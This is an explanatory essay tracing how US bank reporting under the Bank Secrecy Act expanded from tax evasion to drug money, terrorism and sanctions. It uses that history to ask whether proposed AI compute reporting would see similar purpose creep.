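# How financial surveillance spread from drug money to terrorism and sanctions, and whether compute reporting would follow

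## What was bank reporting for before 2001?

Since 1970, United States law has required banks to keep records on their customers and report certain transactions to the government. Congress designed the system to fight tax evasion and organised crime. Officials later used it against drug money, then for counterterrorism, sanctions and export control, and in 2025 and 2026 for immigration enforcement and against domestic protest. People who worry about dangerous AI have proposed similar reporting for compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models and comes from specialised chips in data centres. Compute reporting means requiring AI developers, cloud providers or chip sellers to tell a government who is using large amounts of compute, and for what. If governments collected these reports to catch dangerous AI development, would they later use them for export control, industrial policy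 or law enforcement too?

Banks report to the government under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), which, despite its name, limits bank secrecy. Just before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which led Congress to rewrite much of the act, a bank had to identify its customers and keep copies of their cheques and statements. It also had to file a currency transaction report (CTR) on cash transactions above $10,000 and a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) when it suspected that a transaction was linked to crime. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, ran the system and shared the reports with other agencies. Congress had designed the system with other targets in mind, but by 2001 most people who knew of it thought of it as a tool against drug traffickers.

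### Tax evasion and foreign accounts

Wright Patman, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House banking committee, held the first hearing on the subject in 1968. According to the Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank critical of the Bank Secrecy Act, Patman opened by listing problems connected to secret foreign bank accounts, including income tax evasion, fraudulent defence contracts and the theft of Treasury bills. Cato also complains that the officials who testified offered anecdotes but no data on how common these problems were.

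The House Committee on Banking and Currency made the case for the bill in March 1970, in *Bank Records and Foreign Transactions* (1970). Its harshest passages concern Americans who banked in countries such as Switzerland, whose secrecy laws kept American investigators out. According to the committee, these accounts let wealthy people evade income tax and let investors ignore the limits on buying shares with borrowed money. It said the accounts also hid the buyers behind corporate takeovers, took in black-market profits from Vietnam and financed organised crime at home. A former US Attorney had called the secret foreign account the largest single tax loophole in American law. Narcotics come up in passing, in a sentence that also covers illegal gambling and "skimming", the removal of casino takings before they are counted for tax.

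Under Title I of Congress's remedy, banks had to keep copies of cheques and records of who held each account and who else could draw on it. These records stayed in the bank, and the committee stressed that investigators could get them only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena. Title II dealt with reports on large cash transactions, cash crossing the border and Americans' dealings with foreign banks. These reports go to the government whether or not anyone is investigating the customer.

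The Act's purpose clause, which sets out what the information is for, covered material with "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings". Congress has since lengthened that list, but even the original version named types of proceeding and no particular crime, so the government could pursue a new kind of criminal without amending it.

The cash report is older than the 1970 Act. Treasury had required such reports since 1945 under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a wartime law on dealings with hostile countries. The U.S. Supreme Court later noted that by 1959 the Treasury Secretary was remarking on their great value to law enforcement. The 1970 Act gave this existing practice a clear legal basis.

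Patman's committee wrote the bill so that the customer would sign the cash report alongside the bank, partly to keep Treasury from pressuring banks to report people without their knowledge. The committee thought such secret reporting raised serious questions about privacy and "simple fairness". The Senate committee read the same words as letting Treasury choose who had to report, and Treasury required only the bank to do so.

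### How drugs moved to the front

By the end of the decade, officials had begun to put drug trafficking ahead of tax evasion among the reasons for the 1970 Act. *Use of Currency and Foreign Account Reports To Detect Narcotics Traffickers* (1979), testimony from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, listed them in that order. Two years later, GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act Reporting Requirements Have Not Yet Met Expectations* (1981) again gave trafficking as the leading example of what Congress had wanted to catch. It also advised repeal unless Treasury could show that the little-used reports were worth their cost. The Act's purpose clause had not changed in the meantime, and its word "criminal" covered both drug dealers and tax evaders.

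The Money Laundering Control Act of 1986, part of a larger Anti-Drug Abuse Act, made money laundering a federal crime. Money laundering means disguising the proceeds of crime as lawful income. FinCEN's timeline of its own history traces the law to law enforcement's search for "new weapons to combat drug trafficking". Laundering had not previously been a federal crime in itself, as Baldwin and Koslosky point out in *Financial Institutions, Government, and 'Mission Creep'*, so a CTR could only help to prove some other offence. The new law made it a crime to knowingly move criminal proceeds to hide where they came from or to avoid a reporting requirement. It also made it a crime to knowingly spend more than $10,000 of such money, with a possible ten years in prison.

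The same Act made structuring a crime, meaning breaking up cash transactions to stay under the reporting threshold. It also allowed the government to seize property over BSA violations and required banks to set up compliance procedures, according to FinCEN's *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws*. Agencies other than those that collected the reports were already using them. *Bank Secrecy Act: Treasury Can Improve Implementation of the Act* (1986), a federal review, found that the Customs Service and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) were the main users in Florida and California, and that the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration used the data for crimes unrelated to currency rules.

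A second drug law, in 1988, expanded the definition of a "financial institution" to include car dealers and people who handle property sales. It also made banks verify the identity of anyone who bought more than $3,000 in instruments such as money orders or cashier's cheques. The Annunzio-Wylie Act of 1992 added records of wire transfers and, more importantly, the suspicious activity report. In 1994 Congress required money transmitters and cheque cashers to register with the government.

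Meanwhile Treasury had decided it was collecting more than it could analyse. In April 1990 it created FinCEN, by an internal order, to give the whole government an intelligence and analysis network for money laundering and other financial crimes. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1991) described FinCEN's clients as federal, state, local and foreign law enforcement offices. FinCEN began by reading reports, and in May 1994 it also took over writing the rules about who must file them. Since then it has both set the reporting duties and served the agencies that want more reports.

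Access to the reports had loosened a great deal since the early rules. The regulation in force in 1974 let Treasury share a report when the head of another agency asked in writing, named the information wanted and identified the investigation that needed it. By the later 1990s, FinCEN was supporting more than 165 federal, state and local agencies and issuing about 6,500 intelligence reports a year, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its Project Gateway programme let investigators in every state search its financial databases online.

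The modern SAR was introduced in April 1996, when a single form replaced the criminal referral forms that banks had been sending separately to several agencies. It is in some tension with what the House committee intended in 1970. The committee had refused to let Treasury design selective record-keeping rules, partly because nobody could say whether a bank would have to inform the customers it singled out. The 1992 law resolved that question for suspicious transactions by forbidding banks to tell the customers.

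### A $12,000 deposit and a suspicious wire

Suppose a customer walks into a bank on 10 September 2001 with $12,000 in cash. Because the amount is over $10,000 (several smaller deposits on the same day would count together), the teller checks whether the customer is exempt, as some established businesses with a regular cash trade were. This customer is not, so the teller asks for identification and fills in a currency transaction report (CTR) with the customer's name, address, occupation and social security number, the same details for anyone the customer is acting for, and a description of the cash.

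Within fifteen days the bank sends the form to an IRS computing centre in Detroit, which enters it in the government's database. The bank files the form whether or not anyone suspects the customer of wrongdoing. IRS and Customs investigators can look it up without a warrant or subpoena. So can FinCEN's analysts, who search on behalf of other agencies, and state police, who have access through Gateway.

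The bank does not have to tell the customer about the report but may do so, and its request for identification suggests one anyway. A customer who responds by depositing $9,000 today and $3,000 tomorrow to keep the bank from filing commits a federal crime, even if the money is legal, such as the proceeds from selling a boat.

Banks handle wire transfers differently. Suppose a customer who runs a small laundry asks the bank to send $40,000 to a company abroad with which the laundry has no obvious business. Because the transfer is for $3,000 or more, the bank records the sender, the amount, the recipient and the recipient's bank. That record stays in the bank. But a clerk finds the payment strange and tells the bank's compliance officer, who has to decide whether the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the BSA's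 rules, or that the payment has no apparent lawful purpose. If so, and the payment is for at least $5,000, the bank has thirty days to file a SAR, or sixty if it cannot identify a suspect.

A SAR contains the bank's own account of what looked wrong, so it is much more informative than a CTR but depends much more on one employee's judgement. It goes to FinCEN's system, where federal investigators, prosecutors and bank supervisors can read it, and state investigators can read it through Gateway. The bank may let the wire go through, but it must not tell the customer about the report, so the laundry's owner may never learn that it exists. The law protects the bank from a lawsuit over the report if the suspicion turns out to be baseless.

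Both reports depend on the bank knowing who its customer is. In 1970 the House committee was already using "know your customer" (KYC) for the duty to record who holds an account, and from mid-1972 banks also had to take a taxpayer number for new accounts. In its stricter form, KYC means understanding what a customer does for a living and what transactions to expect. The federal bank regulators proposed to make this stricter form compulsory in December 1998, but withdrew the plan the following March after the public sent many hostile letters. A month later, Gregory Nojeim of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) raised wider objections to the reporting system before two House subcommittees, in *Financial Privacy, Reporting Requirements Under the Bank Secrecy Act* (1999). So in September 2001 many banks practiced strict KYC to spot suspicious payments, but no general rule required it.

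### What the courts allowed

The first challenge to the Act came in June 1972 from the ACLU, a California bank, a bankers' association and several depositors. They argued mainly that the law made banks search their customers on the government's behalf, in breach of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. A lower court agreed in part and struck down the domestic reporting provisions, because the statute would let Treasury demand reports on practically every domestic transaction, down to personal cheques.

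The Supreme Court reversed, by six votes to three, in *California Bankers Assn. v. Shultz* (1974). The majority held that requiring banks to keep records was not a search, because the bank was a party to the transactions and the government still needed legal process to see the records. It also held that reports on foreign dealings fell within Congress's broad power over foreign commerce, and that domestic cash reports did not violate the banks' rights. The Court did not decide whether domestic reports violated customers' rights, because none of the depositors claimed to have made a cash transaction above $10,000 and so none had standing. It considered the ACLU's fear that investigators would use bank records to identify its members and donors premature.

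The majority examined only the regulations Treasury had issued, not others the statute would have permitted. Justice Lewis Powell, joined by Justice Harry Blackmun, accepted this but wrote separately to warn that a "significant extension" of the reporting rules would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions". "Financial transactions can reveal much about a person's activities, associations, and beliefs," Powell wrote, and he saw a particular risk of abuse where officials could get the information without going to a judge. The majority needed at least one of those two votes. Justice William Douglas, in dissent, criticized the purpose clause. He argued that reports from bookshops, hardware stores and chemists would also be useful to investigators, so usefulness alone could justify almost anything.

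Two years later Powell wrote the opinion in *United States v. Miller* (1976), a case about moonshine. Firefighters at a burning warehouse in Georgia had found a 7,500-gallon distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey. Mitch Miller rented the building. Treasury agents took grand jury subpoenas to his two banks, which gave them access to his microfilmed records without telling him. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective and that the trial court should have excluded the evidence.

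The Court held, with two dissents, that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records. They belonged to the banks, and a depositor who reveals his affairs to a bank takes the risk that the bank will pass them on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. Powell wrote that the rule holds even if someone hands over information "on the assumption that it will be used only for a limited purpose", which bears directly on the reuse of data. In a footnote, he distinguished the case from his own warning in *Shultz* because the investigators in Miller's case had used narrow subpoenas and had made no sweeping inquiry.

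Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. The privacy group EPIC's summary, *Right to Financial Privacy Act*, explains that federal agencies generally had to give customers notice and a chance to object before a bank handed over their records. Agencies can proceed with a search warrant, an administrative or judicial subpoena, or sometimes just a formal written request, and a court can delay the notice. The Act binds only the federal government. It also exempts anything that another federal law requires banks to report, which covered CTRs from the start and SARs later, so it did nothing for the depositor with $12,000 in cash. Grand jury subpoenas are exempt from the notice rule too, so the Act would not have given Miller a right to hear about the ones agents took to his banks.

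### More aims, or more people

This history includes two kinds of growth that are easy to confuse. Purpose expansion, also called function creep or mission creep, means using records or reporting duties created for one aim to serve another. Scope expansion means covering more people, firms or transactions for the same aim, as Congress did in 1988 when it made car dealers report cash. The turn to drug money was a mild case of purpose expansion, since traffickers were criminals and the 1970 clause had always allowed for criminal investigations. FinCEN's later work is a clearer example. Its *Recognizing 20 Years of Protecting the U.S. and International Financial Systems* describes how the bureau "evolved" from money laundering to "new missions" that include terrorist financing and fraud.

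The scope of financial surveillance can also shrink. Treasury's first regulations, in April 1972, made banks copy every cheque. Within a year, Treasury had exempted cheques of $100 or less. One official estimated that this exempted 90% of personal cheques.

The cash threshold, by contrast, fell in real terms because Treasury set it at $10,000 in 1945 and has never adjusted it for inflation. *Financial Surveillance Is Expanding Before Our Eyes* (Anthony, 2026) puts the 1945 sum at around $180,000 in today's money and notes that $10,000 would still have bought two new Corvettes in 1970. Anthony writes for the Cato Institute and wants the Act cut back or repealed, but the decline is hard to dispute. The *Shultz* majority had accepted the cash reports as covering "abnormally large" transactions. By 2018 most of them covered much more ordinary sums. According to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020),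 doubling the threshold would have cut the number of cash reports that year by 65%, so about two-thirds of them concerned sums between $10,000 and $20,000.

Powell's warning was mostly about scope, so a court can use it when officials openly lower a reporting threshold. It helps much less against inflation, which brings more transactions under the rules without any decision that a customer could challenge. The two cases offer very little protection when the government uses reports for new purposes, because *Miller* makes the customer's belief in a limited purpose irrelevant. The warning still has some force. When FinCEN recently cut the cash reporting threshold to $200 for certain businesses near the Mexican border, one small firm expected to go from nine reports a week to 50,000. A federal court in Texas found that the order probably violated the Fourth Amendment and suspended it, and a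 court in California issued a similar injunction. FinCEN then reissued the order with a higher threshold and applied it to a much larger area.

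## What did Title III of the USA PATRIOT Act change?

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, forty-five days after the attacks. Title III amended the BSA and the money-laundering statutes in more than forty sections. Most of its contents predated the attacks. Congress took up stalled money-laundering bills, revived part of a rule that bank regulators had dropped in 1999, and extended banks' existing duties to many other businesses. The main change made because of terrorism was to let intelligence agencies use BSA reports.

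### The bills that were already waiting

On 3 August 2001, five weeks before the 11 September attacks, Senator Carl Levin of Michigan introduced the Money Laundering Abatement Act. The bill drew on almost three years of work by his staff on a Senate investigations subcommittee. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2001), Levin estimated that criminals laundered at least $1 trillion a year, about half of it through American banks. He said this held back the fight against corruption, drug trafficking and organised crime, but did not include terrorism in that list.

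Levin's examples fitted those aims. Raúl Salinas, the brother of a former president of Mexico, had put almost $100 million into Citibank's private bank, and one of its bankers in London worked on a Salinas account for years without knowing whose it was. M.A. Bank had moved hundreds of millions of dollars, including $7.7 million in drug money, through a correspondent account at Citibank in New York (an account that one bank holds at another to move money). It had a Cayman Islands licence but no office anywhere, so when the Cayman authorities decided to close it, they did not at first know where to go. John Mathewson, who had owned another Cayman bank, testified that 95% of its 2,000 clients were American and that probably all of them were evading tax. Patman's committee had made much the same complaint about Swiss accounts in 1970.

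Other provisions came from a bill by Senator John Kerry of Massachusetts, which had a nearly identical counterpart in the House. *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules* (Murphy, 2001) summarised the pending bills for Congress on 31 August, before the September 11 attacks. Kerry's bill would have let Treasury impose special rules on dealings with suspect foreign jurisdictions, which became section 311 of the PATRIOT Act. It would also have protected banks from lawsuits over their reports (now section 351), let banks warn each other about dishonest employees (section 355), and punished breaches of geographic targeting orders (section 353), which impose extra reporting in one area for a limited time. A third bill, from Senator Tom Daschle, would have given American courts power over foreigners who laundered money partly in the United States, as section 317 now does.

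None of this had been close to becoming law. The House banking committee approved a bill very similar to Kerry's in June 2000, 31 to 1, but House leaders never brought it to a vote, according to *House Adopts Terrorism Bill That Limits Flow Of Cash*, a press report reposted by the Media Awareness Project. *International Money Laundering Abatement and Anti-Terrorist Financing Act of 2001*, a Congressional Research Service report from December 2001, says that several Congresses had examined the money laundering laws, but no bill had enough support until the attacks.

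Congress then moved quickly. The Senate banking committee held a hearing on 26 September and approved its bill by 21 votes to none on 4 October. The House passed its version by 412 to 1 on 17 October. An earlier House draft also had provisions against online gambling, but the Senate bill had none, and keeping them could have delayed agreement.

In the Congressional Record (2001) for 25 October, the day of the Senate's final vote, Levin said that his own bill had supplied the checks on foreign accounts (section 312), the ban on serving shell banks such as M.A. Bank (313), the treatment of foreign corruption as a laundering offence (315) and the power to seize money from foreign banks' American accounts (319). He credited customer identification (326) to Michael Oxley, who chaired the House committee, and compliance programmes (352) to Paul Sarbanes, who chaired the Senate one. Sarbanes called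 the title a tool against terrorism, drugs and organised crime, and added that "it should have been done a long time ago". Kerry also told the Senate that the targets included drug traffickers, arms dealers and human traffickers (Congressional Record, 2001).

The sponsors did not hide the wider aims, but the terrorism label did affect how carefully Congress limited the powers. Several senators welcomed a clause under which many of the act's new surveillance powers would expire after four years. Title III had a much weaker check. Its provisions would lapse only if Congress passed a resolution to end them, and Congress repealed even that clause in 2004.

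### What was old and what was new

| Section | Before October 2001 | What Congress added | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 311 | Treasury had no such power | Treasury may restrict dealings with foreign banks or countries it considers a laundering risk | Laundering of all kinds |
| 312 | Guidance, from January 2001, on accounts for foreign officials | A duty to check foreign banks' accounts and wealthy foreigners' accounts | Corruption, drug money, fraud |
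| 313 | Each bank chose whether to serve shell banks | A ban | Laundering |
| 314 | Investigators approached banks one by one | Investigators can ask banks across the country about a named suspect | Terrorism and laundering |
| 319 | Foreign banks could contest seizures as innocent owners | Power to seize an equal sum, and to subpoena records held abroad | Recovering criminal proceeds |
| 326 | Banks took a taxpayer number, and strict KYC was voluntary | A duty to verify identity and check names against terrorist lists | Tracing terrorists and launderers |
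| 352 | Bank regulators had required compliance programmes since 1987 | The same duty for every kind of "financial institution", with exemptions at Treasury's choice | Laundering |
| 356 | Banks filed SARs | Securities brokers file them too | Laundering |
| 358 | SARs went to investigators and bank supervisors | Intelligence agencies may have them | International terrorism |
| 361 | FinCEN existed by Treasury's own order | A permanent bureau with duties set by Congress | Both |

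The provisions on foreign banks were the most legally novel and the least motivated by terrorism. Under section 312, an American firm that holds an account for an offshore bank, or for a bank in a country with weak laundering controls, must learn who owns that bank, watch the account closely and find out whether other banks are using it. For private accounts of $1 million or more held for foreigners, the firm must establish who really owns the money and where it came from. It must look even more closely at the account of a senior foreign politician, or of a politician's relative or close associate. Levin's bill had applied the duty to banks only. Before Congress passed the rule, the Senate committee replaced "banks" with "financial institutions", which extended it to brokers, insurers and money changers.

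Before the shell-bank ban, Bank of America and Chase Manhattan already had policies against accepting shell banks as customers, but Citibank still accepted them. The Pacific island of Nauru alone had licensed about 400 shell banks. The ban's only exception is for shell branches of real banks that a regulator supervises.

Section 319 made it easier to seize criminal money deposited in foreign banks. Suppose a drug dealer puts $1 million into a foreign bank that has a correspondent account in New York. Prosecutors who went after the New York account used to lose, because the foreign bank counted as the owner of the money in it and could argue that it had done nothing wrong. *Title III of the USA PATRIOT Act*, a guide by Dinh, a former Justice Department official who helped write the act, explains that the law now treats the dealer's deposit as if it had gone straight into the New York account.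 The government can seize $1 million there without showing that it is the same money, and normally only the dealer can object in court.

Section 319 also lets Treasury or the Attorney General subpoena the foreign bank's records, including those it keeps abroad. Investigators previously needed a treaty request and the help of a foreign government. If the bank refuses, the American bank that holds its account must close it within ten business days of being told to, or pay up to $10,000 a day. This threat is powerful because few international banks can do without dollar accounts in New York.

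The smaller sections of Title III also had mixed purposes. Before 2001, American prosecutors could bring laundering cases over only a few foreign crimes, such as drug trafficking and bank fraud. Section 315 added bribery, theft of public money and certain export-control violations. Section 371 made it a crime to smuggle more than $10,000 in cash across the border. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1998 that the government could not confiscate $357,144 from a traveller who had failed to report it, partly because that failure was the only offence. Congress responded by making the concealment itself a crime. Section 359 had a more obvious link to terrorism. It brought informal money-transfer networks, which often operate outside the banks and rely on trust between dealers, clearly under the BSA.

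### What became of the "Know Your Customer" rule

On 7 December 1998, four bank regulators proposed a rule that would have required banks to establish who each customer was, find out where the customer's money came from, work out what transactions to expect, watch for anything that did not match, and report whatever looked suspicious. The Federal Reserve (1998) said that banks would need to build "customer profiles" to do this. It also gave a practical reason for making the system compulsory. Some banks already asked these questions, and their customers objected because other banks did not. If every bank had to ask, no bank would lose business by asking.

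The FDIC's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999) reports that the agency alone received 254,394 comments on the proposed rule, of which 105 were in favour. Most came from private citizens who saw the rule as an invasion of privacy. Banks complained about the cost, the distraction from preparing their computers for the year 2000, and the risk of losing customers to firms the rule did not cover. The agencies withdrew it on 23 March 1999. Even then, *"Know Your Customer" Requirements* (1999), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, maintained that banks should have such procedures and noted that most national banks already did.

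Congress had been more willing than the public to accept KYC rules. In 1998 the House passed a bill that would have ordered Treasury to write them, but it never became law. Meanwhile, Murphy points out, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was imposing similar duties on individual international banks after laundering investigations, without any general rule.

Section 326 brought back the first of the five parts. Treasury and the other regulators had to set minimum standards for verifying the identity of anyone opening an account, and banks had to compare names with government lists of terrorists. The rules followed in May 2003. For most customers, section 326 did not require a bank to ask where the money came from or to predict what the customer would do with it. Congress required banks to ask about the source of the money only for the large private accounts of foreigners covered by section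 312.

The rest of the 1998 rule returned later. Since May 2018, a rule that FinCEN issued in 2016 has required banks to understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship well enough to develop a risk profile, which is very close to the "customer profiles" of 1998. The attacks therefore reversed only part of the public's victory at first, and the most intrusive parts of the rule took almost two decades to come back. But after October 2001 it was settled that the government could make banks verify what they knew about their customers, and the argument was about how much they should know.

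### More firms under the old rules

Since 1987 banks had needed written compliance programmes with internal controls, staff training, independent testing and someone in charge. Section 352 requires nearly the same four things of every financial institution. The BSA defines that term broadly enough to include pawnbrokers, travel agents and car dealers, so Treasury temporarily exempted many of them.

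Section 356 required Treasury to propose SAR rules for securities brokers by the start of 2002 and allowed it to do the same for firms trading futures. This addressed one of the banks' complaints from 1999, because customers who disliked the questions would have fewer places to go. Ron Paul, a Texas Republican and the only House member to vote against the bill on 17 October, objected to the section, saying it would lead the authorities "to waste time snooping through the financial records of innocent Americans".

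Section 365 required any business that received more than $10,000 in cash to report it to FinCEN. Tax law already required businesses to report such payments to the IRS, so most of the information was not new, but it now also went to a bureau that served all of law enforcement. Sections 352 and 356 are fairly clear examples of scope expansion. Section 365 is closer to purpose expansion, because it made a report that existed for tax collection available for other purposes.

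### Intelligence agencies and the purpose clause

Section 358 most plainly changed what the reports were for. It let Treasury pass SARs to intelligence agencies for work against international terrorism. It also amended the Right to Financial Privacy Act and the law on credit reports to give these agencies easier access to records from banks and credit bureaus. Finally, it rewrote the BSA's purpose clause, which Congress rewrote again in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, in force from 1 January 2021.

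| Version | What the reports should be useful for | What the change newly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | "criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings" | Use in any case of these types, whatever the crime |
| 2001 | Adds "intelligence or counterintelligence activities, including analysis, to protect against international terrorism" | Intelligence work with no criminal case in view |
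| 2021 | Adds "risk assessments", and changes the end of the 2001 wording to "to protect against terrorism" | General studies of risk, and intelligence work on domestic terrorism |

The clause matters in practice because another part of the BSA lets Treasury share reports only for purposes consistent with the act. When Congress adds a purpose, it also expands the acceptable reasons for requesting those reports.

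The 1970 wording tied the reports to investigations or proceedings, and the 2001 change loosened that tie by adding the word "analysis". This was a larger change than it looks. A criminal investigation begins with a suspected offence and may end in a trial, where a defence lawyer can ask how the police got their evidence. But an intelligence analyst may search for connections among people whom nobody has accused of anything, and usually no court reviews the result.

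The 2021 version removed the word "international". Investigators had always been able to use bank reports against an American bomber, because bombing is a crime. The new wording also let intelligence analysts use them to study domestic groups before anyone had identified a crime. Congress added other purposes, including assessing financial risks to "safeguard the national security of the United States". That phrase seems broad enough to cover most government interests, although the text connects it to laundering, terrorist finance, tax evasion and fraud.

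In section 361, Congress wrote FinCEN and its work for the police into law, and told the bureau to support intelligence work against international terrorism as well. Until then, Treasury could in principle have abolished the bureau by internal order, just as it had created it. Congress also included an unusual safeguard by requiring Treasury to write procedures on who could see the data and how they could use it, including a way to screen out information "closely associated with the exercise of constitutional rights".

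### Did anti-laundering tools suit terrorist money?

Launderers move the profits of crime, usually in large sums, and often have no honest business that would explain them, so an attentive bank has a fair chance of noticing. Terrorists need much less money, and it may come from a salary or a charitable donation. It becomes criminal only because of what they intend to do with it, which a bank cannot see in an account statement.

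The attacks were a good test because investigators reconstructed their finances in detail. *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot*, a study by the 9/11 Commission's staff, puts the cost at between $400,000 and $500,000, of which about $300,000 passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts. About $130,000 arrived by wire, mostly from Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, who worked for a computer wholesaler in Dubai and kept the cash at home. His largest transfer was $70,000, in September 2000. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who led the plot, was annoyed because he thought so large a sum might alert the security services. Ali was not worried because computer companies in Dubai routinely moved such amounts.

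Two of the 9/11 hijackers opened an account in San Diego with $9,900, which was too little to require a currency transaction report (CTR) even if it was all cash. No bank filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) on any of the hijackers before the attacks, and the 9/11 Commission staff concluded that none should have, even with hindsight. The staff thought the controls had not failed, because they were not designed to catch payments like these.

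The new provisions on foreign banks would probably not have changed this. Ali's bank transfers to Florida went through Citibank's correspondent account for an exchange house in Dubai. The exchange house was an ordinary business with a physical office, so the shell-bank ban would not have applied to it, and extra checks on the account would have shown a busy exchange house sending money around the world.

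It is also not certain that the money came from crime. The staff never found out where al-Qaeda got it. Some of the smaller transfers, from Germany, apparently came from the account of the hijacker Marwan al-Shehhi. He was still drawing a military salary from the United Arab Emirates, and that salary may have paid for part of the plot.

The 9/11 Commission's *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States* describes several attempts to help banks spot terrorists. The FBI drew up a profile of the hijackers, who came to the bank in groups, called themselves students and spent a lot on flight schools and first-class air fares. That profile might catch an exact repeat of the plot. A group of the largest New York banks worked with government investigators for two years on a better profile and concluded that they could not produce one. Fund-raising involves larger sums but is no easier to detect.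 A charity that collects small donations and wires them to Chechnya or Afghanistan looks the same to its bank whether the money ends up with refugees or fighters. The staff feared that banks without useful signs to look for would fall back on religion or nationality, which would be unfair to customers and overwhelm investigators with useless reports.

Before the act passed, the ACLU's *Letter to the House Urging Opposition to the "Financial Anti-Terrorism Act"* (2001) accepted that the government needed to cut off terrorists' money, but argued that the House bill went far beyond that goal and gave the government more ways to invade people's privacy. Levin's account of where the provisions came from largely supports this argument. The provisions were not necessarily bad. The case for shutting out M.A. Bank was already strong before the September 11 attacks, but it was based on drug money and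 corruption, and Congress could have debated it on those grounds.

Supporters saw money laundering and terrorism as connected, and Sarbanes called money laundering a "transmission belt" for terrorists. Kerry had a better argument, based on an earlier investigation of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which had laundered billions of dollars before regulators closed it in 1991. It later emerged that Osama bin Laden had held accounts there, and Kerry believed that the closure had hurt bin Laden badly. A bank that doesn't check its customers is useful to every kind of criminal, so closing it can serve several aims at once. The BCCI case supports action against banks that tolerate crime, but it is much weaker evidence that law-abiding banks can recognise a terrorist among their customers.

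The commission's staff also thought that bank scrutiny forces terrorists to raise money in secret, which is slower and riskier. They considered this deterrent effect significant but admitted that nobody could measure it. Their guess is reasonable, but people could use an unmeasurable effect to justify almost any amount of reporting.

The best argument for the records is that they help investigators find people the government already suspects. By August 2001 American officials had reason to believe that two al-Qaeda operatives, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were in the country. Both had accounts in their own names at small banks in New Jersey. They used their debit cards until the day before the attacks, including to pay for hotel rooms, and on 27 August al-Hazmi used his to buy tickets for the flight they would hijack. Two other hijackers had opened accounts at the same times as al-Hazmi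 and given the same addresses, so the pair's accounts also led to theirs. The staff believed that with quick access to these records, the FBI could have found the pair and perhaps some of the other hijackers.

Before the September 11 attacks, the FBI was very unlikely to find al-Mihdhar through bank records. The country had thousands of banks, an agent would have had to guess which ones to ask, and a subpoena could take weeks. After the attacks, the FBI set up a section that could get records from banks at any hour. Its founder told the 9/11 Commission's staff that it would now find al-Mihdhar "in a heartbeat". He was praising his own system, but the staff cited other evidence, including several occasions when the FBI had used financial tracking to locate terrorists abroad and prevent attacks.

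Tracing depends on accurate names, so section 326 fits the new aim better than most of Title III. The hijackers used their real names, but some bank employees had entered a date of birth or a visa number in the box for a Social Security number, which could have defeated a search. Ali's transfers show the value and the limits of checking identity. The first exchange house he used copied his work identification and noted his telephone number, which later helped the FBI identify him. He sent the rest through another that did not ask for identification, but he still gave it enough personal details for the FBI to see through his aliases afterwards.

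The records that would have led the FBI to al-Hazmi were his account forms and card payments, which his banks held and the FBI could have subpoenaed once it knew where to look. It would not have needed a SAR or CTR. The tracing argument is therefore a good reason to identify customers properly and make bank records quick to search, but a much weaker reason to make brokers file SARs or to send millions of reports about other people to a database that intelligence agencies can use. Even the quick searches relied on the banks' goodwill, and the staff warned that banks might become less helpful if the government used its emergency procedures when there was no emergency.

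## How did sanctions and export controls come to rely on bank reporting?

American sanctions rest on emergency economic powers, mostly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, rather than on the Bank Secrecy Act. The president declares a national emergency over a foreign threat and orders Americans to stop dealing with the people or governments behind it. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers sanctions, then publishes their names. A bank holding a listed person's money must usually freeze it, then report it to OFAC within ten business days. This duty applies even if nobody suspects a crime, and OFAC can fine a bank that lets a payment through by mistake.

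The BSA is less strict about the payment itself, since a bank that files a SAR may usually let it go through. But a bank can't obey either law without knowing who is paying whom, so the same compliance staff generally handle both. Suppose the laundry owner from the earlier example wires $40,000 abroad. Before the money leaves, screening software compares the names on the wire with OFAC's list. If the owner's name resembles a listed one, a clerk tells the two people apart using the address and date of birth that the bank collected to comply with the BSA. Other software checks whether the payment fits the laundry's usual business, and the clerk who clears the sanctions alert may also draft any SAR.

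In December 2004 FinCEN said that if a payment matched certain OFAC lists, including those for terrorists and drug traffickers, the bank's report to OFAC would also count as its SAR, unless the bank knew something else suspicious about the payment. FinCEN also passes information to OFAC. When U.S. Treasury officials announced a large round of sanctions on Russia's suppliers, they said that coordination with FinCEN had "enabled or informed" many of the sanctions.

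### HSBC and BNP Paribas

Two settlements gave banks a strong financial reason to take this work seriously. In December 2012 the British bank HSBC agreed to pay $1.92 billion over failures under both systems. Its American arm had rated Mexico as low risk, so it left more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican subsidiary unmonitored. Drug traffickers, including the Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the bank. HSBC offices abroad had also sent about $660 million through the United States in breach of sanctions on countries such as Iran, Cuba and Sudan, often leaving names out of the payment messages so that American filters would not catch the transfers. Prosecutors agreed not to try the bank if it reformed and accepted an outside monitor for five years.

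The case against BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, was entirely about sanctions. In June 2014 the bank agreed to plead guilty and pay $8.97 billion for moving more than $8.8 billion through the United States for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. Its staff had deleted names from payments and routed money through smaller banks to hide where it came from. New York's bank regulator also barred parts of BNP from clearing dollars through New York for a year.

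The sanctions case cost more than four times as much as the cartel case. BNP's conduct was more deliberate and the sanctioned payments were much larger, so the difference doesn't show that prosecutors cared more about sanctions violations than about drug money. But compliance chiefs would have noticed it when setting their budgets.

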